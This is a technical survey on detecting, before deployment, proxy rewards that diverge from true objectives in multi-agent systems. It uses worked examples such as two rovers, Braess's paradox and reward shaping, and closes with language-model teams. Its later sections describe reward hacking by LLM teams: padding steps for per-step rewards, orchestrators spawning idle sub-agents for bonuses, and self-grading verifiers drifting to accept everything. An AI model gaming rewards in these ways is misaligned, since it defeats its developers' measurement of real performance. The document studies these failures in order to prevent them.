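# Detecting proxy objectives that diverge from true objectives in multi-agent systems before deployment

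## Proxy objectives, true objectives and why they agree in ordinary use

A proxy objective, or proxy, is a measurable quantity that the designer of an AI system rewards in place of the true objective (G), which is what the designer wants from the whole system. Designers use proxies because the true objective is usually hard to observe. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, point out that people's preferences are costly and noisy to collect, and that qualities such as truthfulness and safety are hard to capture in a simple formula. A proxy can work well for a long time and then fail. It diverges from the true objective when behaviour that scores higher on the proxy scores lower on the true objective. Reward hacking is scoring well on the proxy while doing badly on the true objective. Both are especially hard to detect in multi-agent systems, because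 a proxy that tracks G when one agent acts alone can stop tracking it when several learn together.

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, improves by trial and error against a numerical score. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions, which may involve chance (go left with probability 0.3, say). The return is the reward a policy collects over time, usually with later rewards counting for less, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return. In a system with several agents, a joint policy consists of a policy for each agent. An equilibrium, or Nash equilibrium, is a joint policy from which no agent can raise its own reward by changing only its own policy.

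In a small example, two rovers each visit one of two sites, A (worth 10) or B (worth 6). Each rover's proxy is the value of the site it visits. The true objective, G, is the total value of the distinct sites visited, so a second visit to the same site adds nothing. If both rovers go to A, each earns 10 and G is 10. If they split up, they earn 10 and 6, and G is 16. If both go to B, each earns 6 and G is 6. The only equilibrium is both rovers at A, because a rover that switches from A to B drops from 10 to 6 whatever the other does. With a single rover, the proxy and G are equal.

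Before deployment, a designer can often measure G itself, which is impractical afterwards. A simulator of diabetes patients can report every simulated patient's health after every dose of insulin. For language models the measurement needs people, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends checking a finished system with human judgments kept out of training, adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration checks, as well as its proxy score. Each measurement takes money or time, so a designer can do it for a sample of behaviour but can seldom use it as the reward for millions of training steps or run it on every decision after deployment. A test also measures G only for the behaviour that occurs in the test, and this limit causes most of the difficulty.

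### Why a proxy looks sound

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* that designers picture a range of ordinary behaviour and choose a proxy that follows the goal within it. They call this ordinary behaviour the base policy. It might be typical human driving, or a language model before any training on preferences. They define a reward function as a correlated proxy if its correlation r with the true reward is above 0 over the state-action pairs that come up under the base policy.

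The definition is deliberately loose. Any positive r satisfies it, and the proxy and the true reward may differ by any amount at states and actions that the base policy never produces. Laidlaw and colleagues found that the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy in all five settings they checked: traffic control, lockdown policy in a simulated pandemic, insulin dosing, language-model training, and a toy grid in which a robot waters tomatoes. In the toy grid, the true reward depends on how many plants the robot has watered, while the proxy also rewards the robot for standing in a sprinkler, which makes every plant appear watered.

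They also used the same base policy to set the threshold for reward hacking, which occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does. They chose this threshold because a designer whose policy falls below it might have done better to keep the base policy. The rule also excludes two cases. Optimising the true reward with its sign flipped is not reward hacking, because that reward was never a proxy. A trained policy that is mediocre but still better than the base policy doesn't count as reward hacking either.

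How reassuring it is to clear Laidlaw's line depends on the base policy. Much of the theory instead measures regret, which is how far an outcome falls short on G of the best outcome or some other reference. Two rovers at A have a regret of 6 relative to the split. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object that an outcome short of the best can still do good, and propose using the value attained if nobody deploys the agent as the reference. Anything below that value is detrimental. A poor base policy could fall below it, so a trained policy could clear Laidlaw's line and still do more harm than deploying no agent.

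Optimisation leads away from the region where the correlation held because the correlation is weighted by how often the base policy visits each state. States that the base policy almost never reaches have almost no effect on r. If states with a high proxy score and a low true reward were common in ordinary behaviour, they would lower r and the designer would probably notice, so the faults of a proxy that has passed this check tend to lie in rare states. Training favours high proxy scores however rarely the base policy reaches them, so it moves the policy towards the rare states that the proxy overrates. In the insulin setting, the proxy prioritises the monetary cost of insulin, and a policy trained on it takes simulated patients to glucose levels far outside the healthy range, where the base policy seldom goes. In the traffic setting, cars rewarded for average speed learned to block the on-ramp.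 In all five settings, training on the proxy alone brought the true reward below that of the base policy.

The rover example shows the same thing. Suppose that under the base policy each rover independently goes to A or B with probability one half, so the four outcomes are equally likely. When both rovers go to A, the sum of their proxies is 20 and G is 10. When they split up, in either of the two ways, the sum and G are both 16. When both go to B, the sum is 12 and G is 6. The correlation between the sum and G is 1/3, so the sum is a correlated proxy, and the base policy's average G is 12. Now suppose training raises each rover's probability of choosing A.

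| Each rover's probability of choosing A | Average total proxy | Average G |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (base policy) | 16 | 12 |
| 0.625 | 17 | 12.25 |
| 0.75 | 18 | 12 |
| 1 | 20 | 10 |

The proxy rises throughout. G rises slightly, falls back to its starting value by 0.75, and ends below the base policy, which counts as reward hacking under Laidlaw's criterion. A designer who stopped testing at 0.6 would have seen both the proxy and G increase.

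*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the early agreement geometrically, for a single agent. Each policy corresponds to a point in a many-sided solid, whose coordinates record how often the policy takes each action in each state. A reward function corresponds to a direction, and training moves the point as far as possible in the proxy's direction. If the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction are less than 90 degrees apart, early training almost always raises both rewards. When the point reaches a face of the solid, it has to move along that face, which can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true one. In experiments in small artificial environments with randomly drawn rewards, covering 30,400 data points, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. That figure is not a failure rate for real proxies, which people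 choose with some care and then optimise much harder. It does show that the pattern can occur without unusual conditions, though it is far from universal.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

The general observation is older than machine learning. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually quoted as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms that this wording conflates.

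In the regressional form, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for high noise. In the extremal form, selection pushes the system into a region where the relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. For example, an anemometer that is accurate in a breeze may read low in a gale beyond its design limits. In the causal form, the designer's intervention breaks the relationship, as when building many windmills where a model predicts strong wind changes the wind. In the adversarial form, another agent with its own goals makes the proxy diverge from the goal, as in the (possibly legendary) story of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

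In a simple case of the regressional form, the proxy score is M = G + noise, where G is true quality, and G and the noise are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The variance of M is then 2 and the covariance of G with M is 1, so the expected value of G for a given score is M/2. A case selected at a proxy score of 4 has an expected G of 2, and the other 2 points are, on average, noise. A designer who ranks many candidate policies on a noisy test and picks the winner should therefore expect part of the winning margin to disappear on a second test, and half of it if noise and true quality vary equally.

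G still rises with M in this example. A score of 4 predicts a higher G than a score of 3, so G falls short of the score but does not diverge from it. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) proves that normal noise produces only this weak effect, whereas noise with a power-law tail thicker than the goal's own (extreme errors more common than extreme quality) makes proxy and goal negatively correlated among the top scores. A designer who knows only the overall correlation cannot tell these cases apart, because they differ in the tail of the noise.

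Laidlaw's definition captures the extremal form, which is harder to anticipate. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the regressional form to interpolation and the extremal form to extrapolation. Picking basketball players by height alone gives predictably imperfect players, whereas behaviour within the old range gives no warning of a change of regime. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) summarises the literature's shared finding as a gap between proxy and true objective that widens with optimisation pressure and is a property of the proxy, whatever the optimiser intends. This summary fits three of the four forms well but fits the adversarial form badly, because there the other agent's goals cause the gap.

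### What a perfectly safe proxy would require

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines precisely when a proxy cannot diverge from the true objective. For a given environment and set of policies, two reward functions are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in the set in strictly opposite order, so that moving from one policy to the other raises the return under one reward and lowers it under the other. If no such pair exists, the reward functions are unhackable, even if one or both of them rank some policies equally.

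Their cleaning robot example shows that a small change to a proxy can make it hackable. The robot chooses which of three rooms to clean, and each clean room has a true reward of 1. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is unhackable, but one that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic alone (true reward 1) above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen (true reward 2).

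The main theorem applies to any set of policies in which one can vary some policy's action probabilities slightly in every direction without leaving the set. If two reward functions are unhackable on such a set, and neither gives every policy the same return, they rank all the policies in the set identically. The theorem covers the set of all policies that choose actions based on the current state, the set of policies within any fixed margin of the best return, and the set of nearly deterministic policies. A designer therefore cannot avoid this result by considering only well-trained agents.

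The proof is short if policies may also use memory. It mixes a policy that is best under both rewards with one that is worst under both, by tossing a weighted coin at the start to choose between them. Any third policy matches some mixture under the first reward and some mixture under the second. If these two mixtures had different weights, a mixture with a weight halfway between them would beat the third policy under one reward and lose to it under the other, which would contradict unhackability. So the two weights are equal for every policy, and both rewards give the same ranking.

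The result reverses for finite sets of policies. If a finite set contains at least two policies that differ in how often they visit states and take actions, every reward function has a non-trivial unhackable partner that ranks the policies differently. The cleaning robot's two-room proxy is an example.

Later papers restate the theorem inaccurately. Karwowski and colleagues write that in any environment, for any true reward, no non-trivial proxy is guaranteed to be unhackable. This overlooks proxies that rank every policy as the true reward does, and also the result for finite sets of policies. Laidlaw and colleagues come closer with the condition that the proxy equal the true reward up to scaling, but the theorem requires only the same ranking, which adding a constant to every reward does not change. Wang and colleagues describe the definition as covering optimisation that strictly lowers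 true performance, but it requires only that a misranked pair of policies exist, whether or not training finds it. The original abstract is also imprecise, since it states that unhackability holds over all stochastic policies only if one of the rewards is constant, which leaves out rewards that rank policies identically.

Laidlaw and colleagues object that the condition is too restrictive to be useful, since almost no real proxy meets it. Skalse and colleagues partly agree, calling their definition "arguably too strict". A proxy that misranks two policies fails the condition even if training would never reach the better one. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to learn to solve climate change, but a proxy that undervalues solving climate change would still count as hackable. They add that a hackable proxy is far from certain to lead to hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions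 with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also describes Laidlaw's definition as the less strict of the two.

The condition fails as a filter for choosing proxies because it rejects nearly everything a designer could write down. But it does show that, unless a proxy ranks policies exactly as G does, a designer cannot clear it for every policy an agent might learn by inspecting the reward function. The evidence has to come from the policies that training actually reaches. Skalse and colleagues draw much the same practical conclusion, recommending that a learned reward be used to train a policy in a controlled setting and that the policy be validated before deployment.

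### Staying close to the base policy

If proxies fail where the base policy does not go, one remedy is to penalise the agent for going there. Practitioners call this regularisation. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a guarantee for one version of it. Let χ² (chi-squared) be a standard measure of how far the trained policy's mix of states and actions departs from the base policy's mix. With both gains counted in standard deviations under the base policy:

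gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

If both rewards are rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy, and r is their correlation, then the part of the proxy that the true reward does not account for (proxy minus r times true reward) has variance 1 − r². When the mix of states and actions shifts by a chi-squared divergence of χ², the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average of that part to at most √((1 − r²) × χ²). Any proxy gain beyond this limit must come from the true reward. A designer can therefore subtract the limit from the proxy as a penalty during training, and a higher r calls for a smaller penalty.

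The experiments support this. The figures below are median true rewards over five training runs, at the best penalty strength for each setting. Higher values are better.

| Setting | Base policy | Trained on proxy alone | Trained on proxy with χ² penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
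| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not run |
| Tomato grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In the pandemic row, the penalty prevented hacking but recovered only a small part of what training on the true reward achieved. The theory doesn't guarantee a larger gain. The true reward has improved if the right-hand side of the inequality is above zero, but nothing ensures that training can make that side positive. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment in which some policy improves both rewards but the bound is never positive.

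The choice of penalty also matters. Language-model training usually penalises changes in the probabilities of individual actions, and Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty of that type can guarantee an improvement in general. In insulin dosing, for example, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step chooses almost the same actions as the base policy, but the small differences accumulate until the patient is in a state the base policy would hardly ever produce. When a language model gives one answer to one prompt, penalising changes in actions is equivalent to penalising changes in the states reached, but the two will probably differ as models take many steps with tools.

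Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, tightened the bound by training against the worst true reward consistent with a given r. Their work also shows weaknesses in both methods. The guarantee covers only policies that stay within states and actions the base policy sometimes produces; outside them, the true reward could be arbitrarily bad. Policies trained with Laidlaw's penalty still strayed outside in some cases, because the auxiliary network that estimates departure from the base policy had too little training. In addition, r is a rough estimate, and nobody has a principled way to choose it. Liu and colleagues note that Laidlaw's team picked its setting by looking at the true reward, which is impossible when the true reward is unknown. Before deployment, a designer who can measure G on a sample can use those measurements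 to choose the setting.

In the rover example, Laidlaw's inequality gives a bound close to the actual values. When each rover chooses A with probability 0.625, it guarantees an average G of at least 12.19, and the actual average is 12.25. It stops guaranteeing any improvement at a probability of exactly 0.75, which is also where the actual improvement stops. The bound would rarely be this close in a larger problem. If the rovers choose independently and train on the proxy minus the penalty, they settle at a probability of about 0.64 and an average G of 12.24, which is above the base policy's average. Sending one rover to each site would give a G of 16, but neither the proxy nor the penalty pushes them towards it.

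## How other agents make an accurate proxy misleading

In the two-site example, the proxy agrees perfectly with G in any test with a single rover. Adding a second rover makes the proxy an unreliable measure of G, even though the proxy's formula stays the same.

| First rover goes to | Second rover goes to | First rover's proxy | Second rover's proxy | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 10 | 10 | 10 |
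| A | B | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| B | A | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| B | B | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Two rovers that learn well both end up at A, the only equilibrium, and G is 10 where 16 was possible.

Suppose the partner always visits B. If the first rover moves from B to A, its proxy rises from 6 to 10 and G rises from 6 to 16, so the correlation between the proxy and G is +1. If the partner always visits A, the same move still raises the proxy by 4 but lowers G from 16 to 10, so the correlation is −1. If both rovers choose at random, the correlation is about 0.24. When the partner visits A with probability q, the first rover's move from B to A changes the average G by 10 − 16q. The correlations below assume that the first rover picks each site half the time.

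| Partner's probability of visiting A | Change in average G when the first rover picks A over B | Correlation of the first rover's proxy with G |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +10 | 1 |
| 0.25 | +6 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | +2 | 0.24 |
| 0.625 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | −2 | −0.27 |
| 1 | −6 | −1 |

As the partner trains, it visits A more often, which corresponds to moving down the rows of this table. At the start, when the partner picks A about half the time, the first rover's preference for A helps a little. The partner then learns that A gives it a higher proxy reward, and once it visits A more than 62.5% of the time, the first rover's preference does harm. The first rover earns 10 at A throughout, so its own reward does not reflect the change. A designer who tests a rover beside a partner with a fixed policy measures only one row. The same limit applies to factoredness, the share of one agent's possible changes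 that move its own reward and G in the same direction.

The loss can be larger with more agents. In *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues (2014) trained 100 agents to choose among five sections of a beach. A section with x visitors has the value x·e^(−x/7), which is highest at seven visitors, and G is the sum of the five sections' values. The best arrangement puts seven agents on each of four sections and the other 72 on the fifth, which gives a G of about 10.3.

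Suppose each agent's reward is the value of its own section. The 72 agents in the crowd get almost no reward, and any one of them could get about 2.55 by moving to an uncrowded section. If agents can move freely, an even spread of 20 per section is an equilibrium, but G is then only about 5.7. In the one-step version of the experiment, agents trained on their own section's value performed poorly, and agents trained on G did significantly better.

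In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, Wolpert and Tumer (1999) stated the general design problem as finding individual rewards that will produce a high G, assuming that every agent succeeds in earning high reward. They compare the designer to an anti-trust regulator, although a regulator can only add penalties to preferences that people already have, while the designer of artificial agents can choose the whole reward.

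Two rovers rewarded with G itself would not stay together at A, since either could raise its own reward from 10 to 16 by leaving. But when every agent in a large group is rewarded with G, each agent's reward depends mostly on what the others did. Devlin and colleagues warn that the contribution of hundreds of other agents may dwarf an agent's own. Designers therefore keep returning to individual proxies.

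### Braess's paradox

In the rover example, the agents lower G while their own proxies stay at their maximum. In a road network that the mathematician Dietrich Braess described in 1968, agents that follow their proxies also leave themselves worse off.

Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from a start to an end, and each wants the quickest trip. They can go through point P or point Q. The road from the start to P takes n/100 minutes when n drivers use it, and the road from P to the end always takes 45 minutes. The road from the start to Q always takes 45 minutes, and the road from Q to the end takes n/100 minutes. The drivers split evenly, 2,000 to each route, and every trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

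The city then opens a link from P to Q that takes no time to cross. The first driver to use it takes the congestible road to P, the link, and the congestible road from Q. The trip lasts about 40 minutes, a saving of 25. Other drivers follow, and when all 4,000 use the link, every driver uses both congestible roads and the trip takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. A driver who returned to either old route would need 85 minutes, so nobody gains by going back. The table assumes that drivers who don't use the link continue to divide evenly between the old routes.

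| Drivers using the link | Minutes by the link | Minutes by an old route | Average over all drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 65 | 65 |
| 500 | 45 | 67.5 | 64.7 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 70 | 65 |
| 2,000 | 60 | 75 | 67.5 |
| 4,000 | 80 | 85 | 80 |

A trial with one driver would lead a planner to recommend the link, which then adds 15 minutes to everyone's trip. A larger trial can also mislead, since with 500 users the average travel time over all 4,000 drivers falls. The standard comparison between users of a new feature and non-users over the same period favours the link in every row, by 25 minutes at first and still by 5 at the end. It misleads because the users slow down the non-users they are compared with. To find the harm, the planner has to compare the whole network with the link against the whole network without it, after drivers have finished adjusting.

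*Modeling Network Traffic Using Game Theory* (Easley and Kleinberg, 2012) applies the same kind of reasoning to packets on the internet, where how good a path is also depends on how many others take it. If travel times rise linearly with traffic, a new road can raise total travel time at equilibrium by a factor of at most 4/3, and here the factor is 80/65, or about 1.23. In a real example of the effect, congestion around 42nd Street in New York fell when the city temporarily closed the street in 1990.

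The problem is easier to detect in the road network than with the rovers. After full adoption, every driver's own travel time rises from 65 to 80, so someone monitoring only the proxies would notice. When two rovers are both at A, each reports a perfect 10, so someone monitoring only those scores would see no sign of a problem.

### Five ways for agents to spoil one another's proxies

*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) extends the work on Goodhart's law to systems in which several agents each optimise a proxy, and lists five failure modes.

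Accidental steering occurs when several agents together push a system into a condition that at least one of them did not anticipate, and in which that agent's proxy no longer works. Manheim's example is overfishing across regions. Suppose five fleets each see only their own catch, and the fish population collapses if the total passes 100 tonnes. At 15 tonnes each, the total is a safe 75. If one fleet raises its catch to 25, the total is only 85, so a trial of the new policy with any single fleet succeeds. If all five adopt it, the total is 125 and the fishery collapses. Even simple programs can cause accidental steering. Two pricing bots on Amazon, each setting its price by the other's, raised the price of an ordinary biology book to tens of millions of dollars.

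In a coordination failure, agents clash even though their goals are compatible. Manheim models agents that split a budget between bidding for a shared resource and using it. Bidding only moves the resource from one agent to another, so the group loses whatever its members spend on bids, even when they all want the same thing. Research groups lose time this way when they write competing grant applications. The two rovers at A and the drivers on the link fit this mode best.

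In adversarial misalignment, an opponent exploits its knowledge of how another agent, the victim, makes choices. A chess engine may pick the openings the other player handles worst, and the owner of a power plant can time maintenance so that the grid's pricing software sets favourable prices, which Manheim says Enron did legally. One of the models shows why such an attack can escape an audit. The victim's proxy equals its goal plus an irrelevant quantity X, so the victim tends to select states where X is high. The opponent sets its own metric to its own goal multiplied by X. If X averages zero and is independent of the opponent's goal, that metric has no correlation with the opponent's goal over all states, so an auditor who sampled the full range of states would find no sign of the attack. The metric does correlate with the opponent's goal over the states the victim selects.

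Input spoofing and filtering corrupt the evidence the victim learns from. Spoofing creates false evidence, such as fake reviews or market orders that a trader places intending to cancel them. Filtering hides true evidence, as when traders use private exchanges to keep their transactions out of public data. In goal co-option, the opponent controls a system the victim runs or relies on, and directly changes the victim's reward, labels or output. For example, attackers who altered a limited number of training labels made one common type of classifier perform far worse.

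Accidental steering and coordination failure can occur without a hostile agent, and they are the modes most likely to appear when one developer releases many copies of a well-meant system. Manheim defines the other three in terms of an opponent, but they can also occur without malice. An agent whose proxy is sales or audience share may learn to leave out unfavourable facts because doing so raises its score, and any agent that learns from its output then receives filtered evidence.

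The boundaries of this list are not firm. In an earlier draft, *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions*, Manheim hoped that the five modes were exhaustive and did not overlap, but was unsure of both. He classified the exploitation of quirks in a victim's goal as goal co-option in the draft, but as adversarial misalignment in the published paper. He also acknowledges in the paper that his examples mostly involve two parties and that he leaves out groups of agents that collude to manipulate a system.

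Manheim describes the failures as "in some senses unavoidable" because any agent, human or machine, works with a simplified model of its surroundings and so can control them only imperfectly. Other agents make those surroundings much more complex because they act on models of one another. In Texas Hold'em poker, adding a third player multiplies the number of possible deals by roughly a thousand before anyone has placed a bet, and the players must then interpret bets that may be bluffs.

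This shows only that control will be imperfect, not that it will fail badly. Manheim's closing section calls the same failure modes "mitigable or avoidable if anticipated". These claims can both be true, since agents in a complex enough system will interact in some way nobody planned for, but a designer who foresees a particular interaction can often prevent it.

A more serious problem is that the rovers and the drivers don't fit Manheim's explanation, which attributes all five modes to agents whose models do not fully account for the behaviour of others. A rover that could predict its partner perfectly would still go to A. A driver who knew the exact travel time on every road would still take the link, because it is 5 minutes faster than any alternative. Better prediction would not help, but giving the rovers a different reward or putting a barrier across the link would solve the problem.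 These failures are therefore easier to avoid than Manheim's argument implies, but only if the designer has looked at the joint outcome and seen the problem.

### Why reward shaping is safe for equilibria and still risky

Designers often add extra rewards to speed up learning, which is called reward shaping. An agent rewarded only for finishing a long task has little to learn from, so the designer also rewards signs of progress. This can go wrong even with one agent. Devlin and colleagues cite an experiment in which a simulated cyclist received an extra reward for every moment it stayed balanced. It learned to ride in circles and never went to its destination.

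Potential-based shaping prevents this. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds the following to the reward whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, where γ is the factor by which later rewards count for less:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

When the additions are summed along any path, the intermediate potentials cancel. With γ = 1 and a path through states 0, 1 and 2 to an end state whose potential is zero, the sum is (Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + (0 − Φ₂), which equals −Φ₀. A cyclist who rides in a circle gains nothing from the additions, because they sum to zero on returning to the starting state.

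The same cancellation preserves equilibria in games. Shaping changes an agent's return by −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, whatever policies the agents follow. A change of policy therefore raises an agent's return after shaping only if it did so before. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, proved that shaping therefore leaves the game's equilibria unchanged. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, proved the converse, that if a bonus for moving between states does not have the potential-based form, there may be a game whose equilibria it changes.

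The converse only establishes that equilibria change in some game, so they may not change in a particular one. If each rover received a bonus of 3 for visiting B, it would earn 9 there, both rovers would still go to A, and the equilibrium would be unchanged. A bonus of 5 would raise the reward at B to 11, and both rovers would go there. A designer who added that bonus to send one rover to B would instead reduce G from 10 to 6. The potential-based version of the bonus gives 5 on arrival at B and takes 5 back at the end of the episode, so both rovers would still go to A.

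Potential-based shaping therefore preserves bad equilibria as well as good ones. The rovers' only equilibrium is both at A, so no such shaping can make a split stable. A stable split requires changing the game. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives the example of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off cooperating. If each player instead receives the sum of both rewards, then with the usual payoffs mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium. Summing the rewards does not work for the rovers, because the sum of their proxies is 20 when both are at A but 16 if one leaves.

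Many games have several equilibria, and shaping can affect which one the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a small game with two agents. The first agent chooses between a safe branch, which gives a reward of 9, and a risky one, where each agent then picks an action. Matching actions give a reward of 10, and mismatched actions give a penalty of 10. Choosing the safe branch is an equilibrium, and so is choosing the risky branch and matching on either action.

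Each agent learned separately by Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value in each state. Over 100 repetitions of 100,000 episodes, agents without shaping settled on the best outcome 72% of the time. Agents with potentials that favoured matching did so 100% of the time. Agents with potentials that favoured a mismatch did so 0% of the time and settled on the safe branch instead. They never settled on the mismatch because it was not an equilibrium and potential-based shaping could not make it one. Another group received ordinary bonuses, including 30 for entering the mismatched state, and learned to mismatch.

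Shaping can change the outcome because it changes exploration. Devlin and Kudenko proved that potential-based shaping has the same effect as starting an agent's value estimates at the potentials. With one agent and enough time, a poor starting estimate only delays learning. With two, it changes what the first agent tries, which changes what the second agent experiences and learns, and the pair may settle permanently on different behavior. The loss in this game was small (9 instead of 10), but the theorem doesn't limit how large it can be. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026) points out that a game may have several stable equilibria that differ greatly in welfare and safety, and that local convergence results don't determine which one learning will reach.

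Fast, stable training is not a good sign either. The badly shaped agents settled after about 10,000 episodes, while the unshaped agents took 29,000 and usually reached a better outcome. Even after verifying that a shaping term is potential-based, a designer still has to train the agents from several starting points and measure G where they settle. Terms that are not potential-based need more care because, according to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), bonuses for individual agents may encourage free-riding or stabilise bad conventions.

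### Teams of language models trained together

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train teams of language models, often with one model, the orchestrator, dividing a task and delegating the parts. Tests of single models are a poor guide to how such teams behave. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) compared models working alone with teams of the same model. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had the largest gap between the two of any model on one task and the smallest on another, so a small gap on one task did not guarantee a small gap on the next.

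The simplest way to reward a team is to give every agent the shared result, but each agent's reward then also depends on its teammates' luck. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) compared this shared reward with an estimate of what the team's result would have been without a given agent. For one role, the estimate had 41% as much noise as the shared reward with three agents and 9% as much with nine. In teams of nine, agents trained on the estimate beat agents trained on the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. With three agents, a different low-noise signal brought no improvement.

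*Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that few methods train every language model in a team on the unmodified shared result, although agents trained on a plain team reward have matched more complex methods on benchmarks based on the game StarCraft. Whether extra signals are justified therefore depends on the size of the team and the task, and each extra signal is another proxy.

Developers often add a reward for each intermediate step, which a second model or a simple rule assigns. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, lists as an open problem that these frequent rewards can outweigh the single reward for the team's result, so that training steers the team towards whatever earns step rewards. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and 0.1 for each approved step. A team that succeeds 80% of the time in 10 approved steps earns 1.8 on average.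 A team that pads its work to 30 approved steps and succeeds only 40% of the time earns 3.4. Training would therefore reinforce the padding, raising the total reward while halving the success rate.

Padding raises a team's score because the step rewards are added up. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes evidence that summing step rewards is a primary cause of this kind of hacking, and that using the lowest future step reward instead substantially reduces it. In the example, the lowest step reward is 0.1 for both teams, so their scores become 0.9 and 0.5 and the better team wins. In one of the tests in *Stronger-MAS* (2025), an agent receives the team's final result times a fixed weight on every turn, plus a point if its output had a valid format. Repeating the team result on each turn keeps it from shrinking relative to the local reward, although longer episodes would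 still earn more if training added up the turns.

A third approach is to remove the extra rewards before training ends. Zhang describes how Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, trained the orchestrator of its Kimi K2.5 system on the task result plus two bonuses, one for working in parallel and one for having every sub-agent finish. The bonus for parallel work can lead an orchestrator to create sub-agents that do nothing useful. Moonshot reports that it reduced both bonuses to zero during training, so that the final stage rewarded only the task result, but it does not disclose the schedule. Devlin and Kudenko's experiment is still a reason for caution, because a reward that affects early exploration can determine which behavior a team settles on.

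No one knows how often step rewards overwhelm team results in practice. Zhang notices that reported improvements tend to be smaller for methods with many added rewards than for methods with few, but the studies use different tasks and baselines, and Zhang offers the pattern only as a hypothesis.

*Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) provides firmer evidence that a team's reward can describe its behaviour poorly. It applied one training recipe to three games. In one, reward was high and the agents divided the work. In another, reward was also high, but one agent did the work while its partner idled. In the third, reward hardly rose, yet the agents shifted to harvesting sustainably. A designer who looked only at the reward curves would have missed the idle agent in the second game and the improvement in the third.

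When a language model acts as the grader, or verifier, the proxy itself can change during training. Zhang calls one version of this "verifier collusion", although it requires no agreement between the models. If the verifier comes from the same family as the models it grades, they can drift together until its scores carry no information. Choosing a verifier from another family helps, but Zhang considers this fix brittle.

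The drift is easiest to follow when one model both generates answers and judges them. In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), a model judged its own answers against a checklist, and without added safeguards it came to accept almost all of them. With a separate, fixed verifier, rewards can rise only if the generator produces answers that the verifier already scores well. When the generator and verifier share parameters, a training update can also raise the reward by making the verifier more lenient, and nothing in ordinary training favors better answers over leniency. This resembles Manheim's goal co-option, but without an opponent. The model is also likely to be overconfident about the answers it produces most easily, so a designer has to check the verifier on the current policy's answers, which it may misjudge even if it is accurate on a fixed test set.

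A similar failure occurred during the development of *SPELL* (2025), in which one model writes questions, answers them and grades the answers. When the verifier learned only from the majority of its own votes, errors accumulated until it marked every answer correct. The fix was to tie its judgments to rule-based checks on questions that have them. These checks provide some outside evidence about G, but grading the other questions still depends on the verifier's judgment carrying over from the questions with checks.

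A verifier can also stay accurate while the team fails. *$V_1$* (2026) trains a model to write programs and to verify them, and rewards the verifier only when its score is within 0.2 of the true value, which is 1 for a correct program and 0 for an incorrect one. If training includes pairs in which both programs are incorrect, the generator may start to produce empty or plainly wrong programs. The verifier correctly scores these near 0 and earns a high reward. An audit of the verifier's accuracy would not reveal that the programs no longer work, so the designer would have to run them to find out.

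## Measuring whether each agent's reward moves with the true objective

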